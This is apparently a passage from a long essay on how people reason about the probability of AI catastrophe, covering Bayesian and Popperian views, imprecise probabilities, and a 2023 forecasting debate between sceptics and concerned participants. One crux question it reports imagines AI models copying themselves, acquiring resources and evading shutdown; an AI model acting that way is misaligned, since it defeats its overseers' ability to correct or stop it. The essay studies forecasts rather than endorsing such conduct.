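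Calling AI normal is itself a forecast, even without a percentage. The LessWrong essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for inferring continuity with past technologies from gradual effects, and then concluding from that continuity that AI is normal. The effects could be gradual only at first. Narayanan and Kapoor had also ruled out using past technologies to estimate the risk, so they can't rely heavily on past technologies for reassurance.

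They also wrote in 2024 that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Another reader asked how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. The same reader was happy to look for policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but wanted them to help if the risk is high as well. I think this is right, and it makes the advice much harder to follow, because a measure whose downsides are small enough to make it worthwhile when the risk is negligible may achieve very little if the risk is high.

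### Prediction and prophecy

Critical rationalists object to credences themselves. They follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that nobody can show a theory to be true, or even probable. In his view, people guess at explanations, criticise them and keep the ones that survive. The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, is its best-known defender today. He told the podcaster Joe Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, that he accepts Bayes' theorem but rejects the idea that science advances by raising people's credence in true theories.

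Deutsch prefers to judge theories as explanations. His example comes from Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, written when nobody knew whether there was land at the South Pole. Verne argued that there must be a southern continent because the far south has more icebergs than the far north, and icebergs break off glaciers, which form on land. He did not count how often explorers had found continents elsewhere. Deutsch thinks a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its details without spoiling it.

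Deutsch also cites a proof by Popper and David Miller that evidence never supports the part of a theory that goes beyond it. In the earlier umbrella example, the theory is that it is raining, and the evidence is the colleague's wet umbrella. Popper and Miller take the part that goes beyond the evidence to be the statement "if he has a wet umbrella, it is raining", which logicians count as false only if he has the umbrella and it is dry. Before he came in, the woman thought there was a 20 per cent chance of rain, and a 4 per cent chance that it was dry and he would have a wet umbrella. She should therefore have been 96 per cent sure of the "if" statement. Seeing the umbrella raised her credence in rain to 75 per cent, but lowered her credence in the "if" statement to 75 per cent.

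The arithmetic is correct, but I don't think it weakens the case for Bayesian reasoning much. The "if" statement started at 96 per cent mainly because there was an 84 per cent chance that he would have no wet umbrella, which would make the statement automatically true. The woman still has good reason to take a coat.

Deutsch's argument about the future is a stronger objection. Nobody in 1900 could have predicted that physicists would learn to get energy from atomic nuclei, because predicting the discovery in enough detail would have meant making it. Someone told about nuclear power in advance might have forecast that carbon dioxide would never build up in the air, and would still have been wrong, because they could not have foreseen the movement against nuclear power. Deutsch accepts forecasts that follow from good explanations, but calls it prophecy to claim to know things that depend on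 knowledge nobody has yet.

The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. When Walker mentioned this estimate and asked whether people should use such figures to set priorities, Deutsch said "absolutely not". He made an exception for asteroids from the asteroid belt, because a good explanation of their orbits lets us calculate the probability, but he would not extend it even to objects from outside the solar system.

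The fact that nobody can know what people will discover does not by itself show that nobody can say how likely anything is that depends on those discoveries. Deutsch admires a book from around 1970 which argued that the Soviet Union would collapse in about 1984. He calls its argument explanatory and says the date was only five years out. Yet the collapse depended on what millions of people came to believe, so he accepts some forecasts about societies. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that they too can explain their forecast, by what training does to an AI's goals. A critical rationalist has to criticise that explanation before calling their conclusion prophecy.

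In *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, a podcast interview, Deutsch argues that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans do. The editor introducing his essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) describes him as pleading for AGI to be free to form its own conjectures, which several other contributors to the book would consider dangerous. Deutsch also told Walker that a little more knowledge would have saved other human species and earlier civilisations, and that too much scientific knowledge has never destroyed a civilisation. He concludes that people should learn faster, because each discovery gives them new defences.

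That last argument relies on past cases, as he half admits. It also shows only that knowledge can save people, not that they will get it in time. According to *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, his optimism is the belief that problems can be solved, not a prediction that the best outcome is most likely. If future knowledge is unpredictable, people can't count on discovering the defences first.

### Made-up numbers

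Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host the podcast *Increments*, apply these ideas to effective altruism and the rationalist community. Masrani's research was on Bayesian methods in machine learning, so he does not object to the mathematics itself. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* (2020), a letter to a friend who disagreed, Masrani accepts probabilities constrained by data or simulations and rejects those that only express how confident somebody feels.

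Masrani takes a passage in which Ord, starting from the overall view of experts, puts the chance that AI will outperform humans at almost every task within a century at about one in two. Masrani imagines replying, as another expert, that the chance is 0.00001 per cent. Someone in the audience then shouts that both are fools and the true figure is a thousand times greater than one half. Nobody has learned anything, because anyone can defend any number this way, even an impossible one. If they had given arguments, the others could have looked for mistakes.

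When his friend pointed to the superforecasters, Masrani replied that calibration is evidence about the forecaster, but not about the future. In 2019 Scott Alexander made 37 predictions at 80 per cent confidence and got 31 right, or about 84 per cent. He could have shown the same skill by answering pub quiz questions and saying how sure he was of each answer.

I think Masrani draws too little from this. If Alexander is right about 80 per cent of the time when he says 80 per cent, then his 80 per cent forecast for tomorrow's election is useful, whether or not the election has an objective probability. The difficulty with AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, is that nobody has shown such skill on questions of this kind.

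Masrani also proposes a different way to make decisions, in which people think of possible actions, criticise each as hard as they can, ask others to do the same, and take the one that survives. When a friend asked whether to quit his job, Masrani asked if he could go part-time, take a leave of absence or change what he disliked, rather than comparing the expected value of staying and leaving. He treats expected value as one useful form of criticism, best suited to games such as Go, where the goal is clear and a program can play any number of times.

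### Why Alexander gives a number anyway

Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) defends probabilities that do not describe how often something happens in repeated trials, which is what a probability means on the frequentist view. He asks the reader to imagine engineers reporting on whether people could reach Mars by 2050. Nobody would object if they said "very unlikely". But reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 is also very unlikely, so the engineers would need several grades of unlikeliness. Alexander argues that a percentage is just a finer scale that everyone already understands.

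He denies that people who give a number are claiming to know more than they do. A fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. Someone who knows that a coin is biased, but not which way, should also say 50 per cent. The number describes how likely the outcomes are relative to each other, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask.

Alexander's best argument concerns Samotsvety, the forecasting team that put the risk of an AI takeover at 25 per cent. Suppose they say there is a 17 per cent chance that Congress will impeach the president. Their forecasts are well calibrated, and an oil trader who used them would do better than one who used random numbers. He sees no reason not to call this the chance of impeachment. If critics insist it is something else, he offers to call it a "shmrobability". His own estimate of the chance that AI will destroy all humans before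 2100 was 20 per cent.

The argument supports the 20 per cent figure for AI less well than the 17 per cent figure for impeachment. Impeachment forecasts belong to a long series of political forecasts that people have checked, so the trader has a reason to rely on them. Nobody can yet say whether someone who used Alexander's number for AI would do better than someone who used the superforecasters'. Alexander concedes that people hold such probabilities less firmly, but he thinks a number is the clearest way to express even a tentative opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving one.

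He goes further, claiming that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50 per cent. In his view, people should go lower only because they do know things, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world. Masrani and Chugg answered all five of his arguments in an episode called *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, and in their show notes they call one idea about 50 per cent "insane". His claim has a well-known problem. If I know nothing about an object's colour, I might give 50 per cent to its being red. By the same reasoning I should give 50 per cent to blue and 50 per cent to green, which adds up to more than 100 per cent. A probability based on complete ignorance therefore depends on how someone happens to divide up the possibilities.

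Hickman (2024) responds to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She discloses that she works for Metaculus. She argues that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful to policymakers, and that stating them lets people track who has been right about AI's progress.

### Uncertain does not mean safe

The economist Tyler Cowen sees uncertainty as a reason not to dwell on catastrophe. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he writes that nobody had much idea at the start where printing or fossil fuels would lead, and that nobody can foresee the results of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism" and considers every specific scenario rather unlikely. He thinks people become more pessimistic the longer they argue about the future, because it is easier to describe how everything could fail than how it might keep working.

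In his reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander accuses Cowen of reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He imagines astronomers seeing an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. People wouldn't know what to expect, and they wouldn't find that comforting. Someone could list a hundred possibilities, including that the aliens are missionaries, want to buy uranium, or died long ago, and conclude that the chance of them killing us is only 1 per cent. But the possibilities needn't be equally likely, and making the list longer could bring the estimate below 0.5 per cent.

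Extinction also differs from the other items because many different stories could lead to it, so each story can be improbable while extinction is not. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* makes the related point that nobody could have foreseen all the effects of nuclear power on the world, but an engineer can see that a particular reactor design might melt down.

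Cowen has another argument, which Alexander doesn't address. He anticipates the objection that we wouldn't board a plane if we had no idea whether it could land, and replies that we can't stay on the ground, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. He thinks that without AI, people would face that upheaval and might get nothing in return, and he expects AI to help with other existential risks. This argument avoids the fallacy because it compares two uncertain futures without calling either safe. But Cowen isn't very agnostic, since he predicts that the good will considerably outweigh the bad and doubts that international cooperation is possible. And even if the stable period is over, people still have to choose how fast to develop AI. Cowen himself supports alignment research and has funded some.

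### A range instead of a number

Some philosophers and statisticians, including Isaac Levi and Peter Walley, allow a person's belief to be a range of probabilities, a view known as imprecise probability. Someone can then say 50 per cent for a fair coin and "between 10 and 90 per cent" for one they think is biased. Having a range changes which bets a person would accept. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if some event happens. A person who gives the event a single probability of 5 per cent would buy the ticket for anything under £5 and sell it for anything over. A person whose range is 0.01 to 30 per cent would buy it for less than a penny and sell it for more than £30, but could reasonably do neither at any price in between.

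A range seems to suit AI better than a single number, since it shows the lack of evidence. But new evidence doesn't always narrow the range. Suppose someone whose range is 0.01 to 30 per cent learns something that is five times as probable if catastrophe lies ahead as if it doesn't. Bayes' rule then moves the range to 0.05 to 68 per cent.

A range also doesn't say what to do. Suppose a government is considering a pause in AI development that would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. The delay to new medicines would cost ten million lives. Both figures are invented, and the calculation counts only the eight billion people now alive. The expected deaths at each end of the range are:

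| | If the risk is 0.01% | If the risk is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 800,000 | 2.4 billion |
| Pause | 10.7 million | 2.17 billion |

The pause breaks even at a risk of 1.25 per cent. That lies between the superforecasters' median and the AI experts', so the government can't decide by multiplying until it knows where in the range to stand. Several sensible rules give different advice:

| Rule | Advice |
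|---|---|
| Make the worst expected result as good as possible | Pause |
| Make the largest possible regret as small as possible | Pause |
| Use the midpoint of the range, about 15% | Pause |
| Use the midpoint in orders of magnitude, about 0.55% | Don't pause |
| Change course only if the whole range favours it | Don't pause |

Regret means how much worse an option turns out than the alternative. If the risk is 0.01 per cent, pausing leads to about 9.9 million more deaths than not pausing. If it is 30 per cent, not pausing leads to 230 million more deaths than pausing. The rule in the last row favours whatever people are already doing, so its recommendation would reverse if AI development had already stopped and someone proposed restarting it.

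One might try to avoid choosing a rule by saying how likely each part of the range is. Bates does something like this in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. He gives a best estimate of 1.6 per cent but prefers to show the whole spread, warning that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. But the government's decision depends on the average. If the government spreads its belief evenly across the orders of magnitude from 0.01 to 30 per cent, half of that belief lies below 0.55 per cent, but the average is about 3.7 per cent, and expected value then favours the pause. Weighting the range therefore produces a single number again, based on weights that somebody had to make up.

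A commenter on the EA Forum post *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* recommends robust decision making, in which planners look for policies that do tolerably well across many possible futures. The commenter imagines a policymaker who, on hearing an exact probability, says only that he wants to halve it. This approach works if halving the risk requires little sacrifice. A safety measure that cut the risk by a hundredth but caused 5,000 deaths would be worthwhile across the whole range of probabilities, since it would save 8,000 lives in expectation at the bottom and 24 million at the top. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach favours measures like this. But if the risk is 30 per cent, a government that takes only such measures fails to save most of the 230 million lives that the pause would have saved.

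### Which version of the claim survives

If nobody can justify a number, careful reasoning can't establish that the probability of catastrophe is several per cent, or that catastrophe is more likely than not. Nor can it establish the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, the most convenient figure for sceptics. People can still argue, without giving a probability, that catastrophe deserves serious attention. Masrani accepted that claim in 2020. He had first decided to do nothing about AI, but changed his mind because Yudkowsky, Alexander and others had successfully criticised that decision. On his account, someone could become concerned by learning to criticise arguments, but not by learning to state credences.

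The same philosophy also led one reader of Deutsch away from concern. This reader had believed for about a decade that AI was humanity's greatest threat, a view picked up almost by default from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the people around it. Deutsch's work persuaded the reader that forecasting the growth of knowledge is impossible in principle. The reader also came to believe that larger language models will never create new explanations, and that a mind that understood the world better than we do would also be morally better. Popper's philosophy can't establish either of those two beliefs, and Masrani shared the philosophy while he was still worried about AI.

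## Why the two sides still disagree after long debate

When careful people's estimates of the same risk differ by a factor of more than a hundred, one side may be reasoning badly. The two sides may also have misunderstood each other, expect different things to happen in the next few years, or have started from different assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, organised a smaller and more intensive debate to find out why they disagreed.

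### The 2023 debate

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and had 22 participants. Half were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and half were concerned that it would.

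The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the risk of extinction below 1 per cent in the tournament and given good explanations. For the other group, the institute wanted people it expected to put the risk above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, suggested the first names, and the institute then looked more widely among AI safety researchers and the effective altruism movement. Because the institute picked both groups for their views, the study shows what happened when these people talked at length, but it can't show how common either view is among careful reasoners.

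| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Measured in odds, the two groups' medians moved by similar proportions. The concerned group's odds fell by a quarter, from 1:3 to 1:4, and the sceptics' odds rose by a fifth. In percentage points, the concerned group moved much further, by five points compared with 0.02 for the sceptics.

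Little of this change in estimates came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, while five sceptics raised theirs and four lowered them. Three of the six concerned participants said they changed their estimates because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring. Only one mentioned something like a new argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

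The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which fewer than a million people survived or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left most people alive would not count. The gap between the two sides remained when the institute asked about a less extreme outcome. For AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the medians were 1 per cent and 32 per cent.

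### Whether they had understood each other

After the tournament, Scott Alexander and others suspected that many superforecasters had never properly encountered the arguments for concern. This time the institute gave the sceptics a reading list on AI risk and three question sessions with specialists, including one from the AI company DeepMind. Each participant also had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's views.

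At the end of the debate, participants listed the best arguments on both sides. The concerned group correctly reported that the sceptics distrusted theories without real examples and thought killing everyone would be very hard. The sceptics correctly reported the concerned group's worries about rapid progress, instrumental convergence and the difficulty of alignment. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main problem.

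One reader of the summary that the Forecasting Research Institute posted on the EA Forum noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out its first claim, that survival requires many things to go right. Soares made the same point when he criticised Carlsmith's premises. The omission matters because this claim is why the concerned group treats disaster as the default. The sceptics had at least encountered it, since one concerned participant explained it during the debate. But people can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and the study did not test whether participants saw this.

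Long debates between scientists don't usually end with one side giving in either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had completed adversarial collaborations, in which researchers who disagree work together on a project. About 34 per cent reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent gave answers the researchers classed as "complicated". *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* recounts that some of these scholars had run new studies together and learned when each side's theory held. The people debating AI couldn't run such experiments on superhuman AI, so they had less reason to change their minds.

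### Whether events by 2030 would settle it

If the two groups disagreed mainly about the next few years, they should have been able to name events that would bring their views together. They and the institute proposed about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's view of the main dispute. The institute turned the best ones into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was by 2030 and what they would think the risk of catastrophe was if that event happened.

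The table gives the groups' median estimates of the risk if each event happened. Their starting medians were 25 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

| If this happens by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% |
| AI kills large numbers of people in one event, and more in another | 17% | 1.3% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 28% | 1% |
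| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 6% | 0.1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 0.1% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for a year | 40% | 0.2% |

A theoretical solution to alignment would remove most of the concerned group's worry but make no difference to the median sceptic, who had never found the theoretical problem convincing. Each group would also learn most if people like its own members changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants saw such a change more as a sign that surprising evidence had appeared than as a reason to follow their friends. If so, participants expected people they trusted to notice good evidence, but did not expect the same of the other side.

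The median participant in each group would not have changed their estimate if the US economy grew by 4 per cent a year or if the government required companies to test AI before release, though both are popular topics.

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The concerned group's median probability was 25 per cent, and the sceptics' was 1 per cent. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, this question would have increased agreement more than any other.

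One such pair, whom the report calls Blake and Yael, began 22.7 percentage points apart. A positive finding would have widened the gap to about 30 points, because Yael would have become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. A negative one would have narrowed it to about 19. Yael put the chance of a positive finding at 31.5 per cent and Blake put it at 15 per cent, so the institute used a figure between the two. On its measure, they could expect the answer to remove about 1.2 points, or 5 per cent, of their disagreement.

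Both of them followed the rule that nobody should expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average. Their disagreement is still expected to narrow because Yael gives the bad news a higher probability than the compromise figure implies. If that figure is right, she will probably end up calmer than she expects. Agreement would come mostly from years passing without the dangerous abilities appearing.

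Even this small effect is uncertain, because people are not used to answering such questions. The concerned participants started with a median estimate of 25 per cent for catastrophe. When they spent about ten minutes estimating the risk if two deadly events happened, their median was 37 per cent. When they spent about an hour on the same question, it was 17 per cent. They had also said that new policies would change their estimates little, but several lowered their estimates when politicians began paying attention to AI.

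*The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, an EA Forum post, praises the project for listing cruxes but argues that they don't help readers improve their own models of the world. This criticism is fair for the questions about whose minds will change, because someone who learns that superforecasters have become worried still needs to know what worried them.

### A disagreement about when

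The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median probability was 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Three sceptics answered "never".

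Sceptics gave several reasons for the long delay. Even after AI could do most mental work, some important tasks might still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. Machines might take much longer to become good at physical work, or people might decide not to use powerful AI widely. The median sceptic gave that last possibility a 20 per cent chance, compared with 4 per cent among the concerned.

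The institute also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes caused by AI or its misuse: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

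The sceptics' median estimates for the three periods add up to more than their median estimate for the total because the median answer to each question can come from a different person. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, concludes from the institute's work that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next thousand years. That is a fair reading, provided "catastrophe" includes a world in which everyone survives but most people are miserable.

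The two groups also differ greatly over extinction, despite their similar totals of 30 and 40 per cent. The concerned group's median probability that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 was 12 per cent, 600 times the sceptics' median of 0.02 per cent. Nobody has a record of forecasting events centuries away, so the similarity of the totals may mean little. Still, it is evidence against the idea that the sceptics simply assume technology will turn out well.

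### Different ideas of what is normal

Misunderstanding and near-term predictions explain so little of the disagreement that Rosenberg and colleagues suggest the groups disagree about more than AI. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but differed over which claims were extraordinary. For the sceptics, it was the claim that humanity, after hundreds of thousands of years, would be wiped out within a century. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would survive alongside something more intelligent, given that the arrival of humans had led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents.

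The two sides also trusted different kinds of argument. The sceptics had seen many elaborate predictions fail and wanted demonstrations. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, and thought past cases were a poor guide to something so new.

The institute's suggestion that the two sides differ in general outlook is the least tested of its explanations, because it inferred the difference from what participants wrote about AI and did not measure their outlook more generally. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute summary pointed out that the concerned group might trust long arguments only when the subject is AI, which would look like special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to argue for it, while a sceptic can cite the past record. On that view, the disagreement causes the difference in how the two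 sides argue, so that difference can't explain the disagreement. Telling these possibilities apart would require seeing how the same people argue about other subjects.

The institute suggests that personality may play a part. The sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, which may mean they were more conscientious, and early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experience. These explanations are tentative because there were only eleven people on each side and no personality tests.

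Differences in values seem to explain very little of the disagreement. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts each side's premises into definitions, facts, causes and morals. Under that scheme, nearly all of the disagreement in the 2023 debate is about facts and causes. One sceptic wrote that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance.

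### How far evidence would have to move them

Bayes' rule shows how large the remaining gap is. The sceptics' final 0.12 per cent is odds of about 0.0012 to 1, and the concerned group's 20 per cent is odds of 0.25 to 1. Dividing one by the other gives:

0.25 / 0.0012014 ≈ 208

To raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.12 to 20 per cent, a sceptic would need evidence about 208 times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Eight independent findings, each twice as probable if catastrophe is coming, would be slightly more than enough. A positive finding on the METR question would move the median sceptic from 0.1 to 1 per cent, a likelihood ratio of about 10. The remaining evidence would need a combined ratio of about 20.

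Such evidence would not bring the two sides into agreement either. If the concerned group accepted the same ratio of 208, its estimate would rise from 20 to 98 per cent. Two people who agree on how strong every piece of evidence is multiply their odds by the same number, so the ratio between their odds never changes. Their percentages get close only when both are near zero or both are near 100.

Bayes' rule doesn't determine which prior to start from, so the two sides can differ by a factor of 208 without either making a mistake in updating. Each side can still criticise the past cases on which the other bases its prior.

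### When reasoners must agree

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people cannot agree to disagree if they have the same prior, update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Under these conditions, their estimates must be equal, even if they have seen different evidence.

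Suppose Anna and Ben both put the probability of catastrophe at 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 99, and each then reads a different confidential report. Anna's report is 20 times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, so she moves to 20 to 99, about 17 per cent. Ben's is a fifth as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, so he moves to 1 to 495, about 0.2 per cent. They tell each other only these new estimates. Since each knows the other started at 1 to 99, Ben can work out that Anna's report had a likelihood ratio of 20, and Anna can work out that Ben's had a ratio of one fifth. If the reports are independent, both should multiply the original odds by 4 (20 × 1/5), which gives 4 to 99, or just under 4 per cent.

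If Anna and Ben had started from different priors without knowing it, the method would fail. When Anna said "17 per cent", Ben would not know whether she had strong evidence or had been worried all along.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper on groups in which any member can act alone, calls the assumption of identical priors problematic and adds that people may find it hard to make their honest estimates common knowledge. Both doubts apply to the 2023 debate, especially the first, because the participants started from such different past cases. They had also spent eight weeks explaining their reasons, so hidden evidence of the kind Anna and Ben had probably no longer accounted for most of their disagreement.

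Aumann's theorem also requires both people to be rational and to know this about each other. The institute discarded thirteen conditional forecasts, 2 per cent of the total, because they were logically inconsistent, and the two groups largely distrusted each other's analysis. Their continued disagreement therefore shows that at least one of the theorem's conditions failed, but it doesn't show which side, if either, reasoned badly.

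Another theorem seems to imply that people will come to agree even when their priors differ. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a result known as the merging of opinions. It applies when two people see the same unending stream of evidence and update by Bayes' rule, and neither gives zero probability to any event the other thinks possible, including unending patterns in the evidence. Each should then be certain that their forecasts of everything still to come will eventually become almost identical.

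The word "eventually" is important. Suppose a coin is either fair or biased so that it lands heads three times in four. A sceptic thinks there is a 0.12 per cent chance that it is biased, and a worried friend thinks there is a 20 per cent chance. They toss it and get these results:

| Tosses | Heads | Sceptic | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.12% | 20% |
| 20 | 15 | 1.6% | 77% |
| 100 | 75 | 99.8% | 99.999% |

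After twenty tosses they are further apart than when they started, although both have updated perfectly. By a hundred tosses they agree.

People may never get as much evidence about AI as a hundred tosses give about a coin. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem sets no deadline for opinions to merge, and the most decisive evidence, the catastrophe itself, might leave nobody to compare estimates. The participants in 2023 also often disagreed about what an event would mean for AI, whereas the sceptic and the friend agree on what a head means. The institute asked how their estimates would change if the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070. Ten said that catastrophe would become more likely, since AI would be very powerful. Eight said it would become less likely, since people would evidently be able to control AI, and four saw no effect. People who interpret the same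 event in opposite ways can disagree more as evidence comes in, and a better grasp of Bayes' rule would not prevent this.

### How much weight to give the other side

If two people think they are equally good judges of the same evidence, neither has much reason to prefer their own estimate just because it is theirs. They might therefore average their estimates, but the result depends on the method. The ordinary average of 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent is about 10 per cent. Many forecasters instead multiply the odds together and take the square root, which gives 1.7 per cent.

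Instead of choosing an average, a reader can ask how sure each side must be that the other is wrong. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the evidence, properly weighed, supports a risk of 20 per cent. That possibility adds 0.2 percentage points to the sceptic's overall estimate, which is more than the sceptics' total of 0.12 per cent. To stay at 0.12 per cent, a sceptic can give it at most a 0.6 per cent chance. That is a lot of confidence, given that the sceptics repeatedly said how little anyone can know about the long run, and one called long-term forecasts of this kind "very unreliable".

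The sceptics reply that if they gave one per cent weight to every frightening estimate, anyone could raise the sceptics' estimates by inventing a number, much as Pascal's mugger does. They need some reason to take this particular estimate seriously. The concerned participants offered more reason than most, since they had studied the subject, defended their reasoning for weeks, and in several cases had strong public forecasting records.

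The same test is easier to pass for the concerned group's median and much harder for extreme pessimists. Someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent can give the sceptics' figure an even chance of being right, provided they would put the risk at about 40 per cent if the sceptics were wrong. Someone who puts the risk at 95 per cent can give the sceptics' figure at most a 5 per cent chance of being right.

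A commenter on the EA Forum summary thought the debate should trouble the concerned group more. The commenter wrote that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records is probably not an exception. The commenter also noted that people who work on AI safety have more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right, their work may be among the most important in history.

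The strength of this objection depends on what the sceptics would have done if the argument had been sound. They said they gave little weight to theoretical arguments without demonstrations, so they might have rejected a good one almost as readily as a bad one. In that case, their rejection is weak evidence against the argument, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Similarly, the concerned group gave little weight to past cases, so its refusal to accept the sceptics' view is weak evidence against that view. The eleven opinions on each side are also not fully independent, because many superforecasters know one another and the institute found much of the concerned group through one network.

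The strongest normative claim, that careful reasoning makes catastrophe easy to foresee, is therefore hard to defend. Eleven people who reasoned carefully, and could state the main arguments for concern, ended with estimates of 2 per cent or lower. Confident dismissal is also hard to defend, since eleven others heard the sceptics' case for weeks and none ended below 2.4 per cent. One side's priors may still be much better than the other's, but showing that requires evidence about AI, not a count of who remained unconvinced. Many of the sceptics had agreed from the start that AI is "dangerous" in the weakest sense, that the risk deserves serious attention. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

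## What produces the belief: reasoning skill, arguments or selection

Both sides of the 2023 debate reasoned carefully, so careful reasoning alone can't explain why one side was so much more worried. The cause of the worry is also unclear in the rationalist community. Its members may worry about superhuman AI because they learned to reason better, because they heard arguments that most people never hear, or because worried people join the community and newcomers pick up the worry from their friends.

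Training in reasoning, arguments about AI, and selection could all contribute to the belief, but only an effect of the training would support the claim that learning to reason rationally leads people to it. If the arguments change people's minds, a good article about AI could persuade someone who has never studied probability. If worried people join the community and calm people leave, it will be full of worried people even if no member changes their mind.

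### Who joins and who teaches

A selection effect is a pattern caused by who joins or stays in a group, rather than by what the group does to them. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a workshop and 100 of them are already worried about AI. The organiser admits 30 per cent of the worried applicants and 5 per cent of the others, so the workshop has 30 participants who are worried and 45 who are not. Before the first class, 40 per cent of the participants are worried, compared with 10 per cent of the applicants.

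Those figures are hypothetical, but Salamon's concern about AI did affect CFAR's admissions. She and Yudkowsky were also worried about AI before they taught anyone, and their worry could have influenced the courses they later designed. A teacher who thinks AI is dangerous may spend a lot of time on multiplying probabilities by stakes, and less on how often confident predictions of disaster have failed. Even if every lesson were sound, students could learn more about reasoning that supports the worry than about reasoning that counters it.

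Some of CFAR's donors raised this problem in 2016, when CFAR tied its work to AI safety. One, a lawyer who had been to an early camp, planned to stop giving. The lawyer expected that staff who worked and socialised almost entirely with people worried about AI would be strongly tempted to look for, teach and discuss only the methods of reasoning that supported the worry. CFAR would also struggle to notice this happening, because few people could tell whether a new thinking technique was making AI any safer, whereas people who work on global warming can check the temperature and people who work on nuclear weapons can count the warheads they have secured. Another donor, who had already held back because CFAR seemed biased in the causes it pushed, stopped giving altogether.

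Defenders of the change replied that people could plan together better if they all knew that everyone in the group was dedicated to AI safety. One thought it might even be an improvement if newcomers were "selected harder for being relevant to AI safety". That may be a sensible way to staff a project, but the more deliberately a group chooses members who share a belief, the less anyone can learn about its training from their agreement.

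Members can also influence one another without offering new arguments. In the experiment with the smoke-filled room, students stayed in their seats because the people beside them looked calm. In a room where everyone looks alarmed, the same tendency would make people more alarmed. It is often reasonable to trust friends whose judgement has been good, but five friends who all got their view from the same essay provide little more evidence than one.

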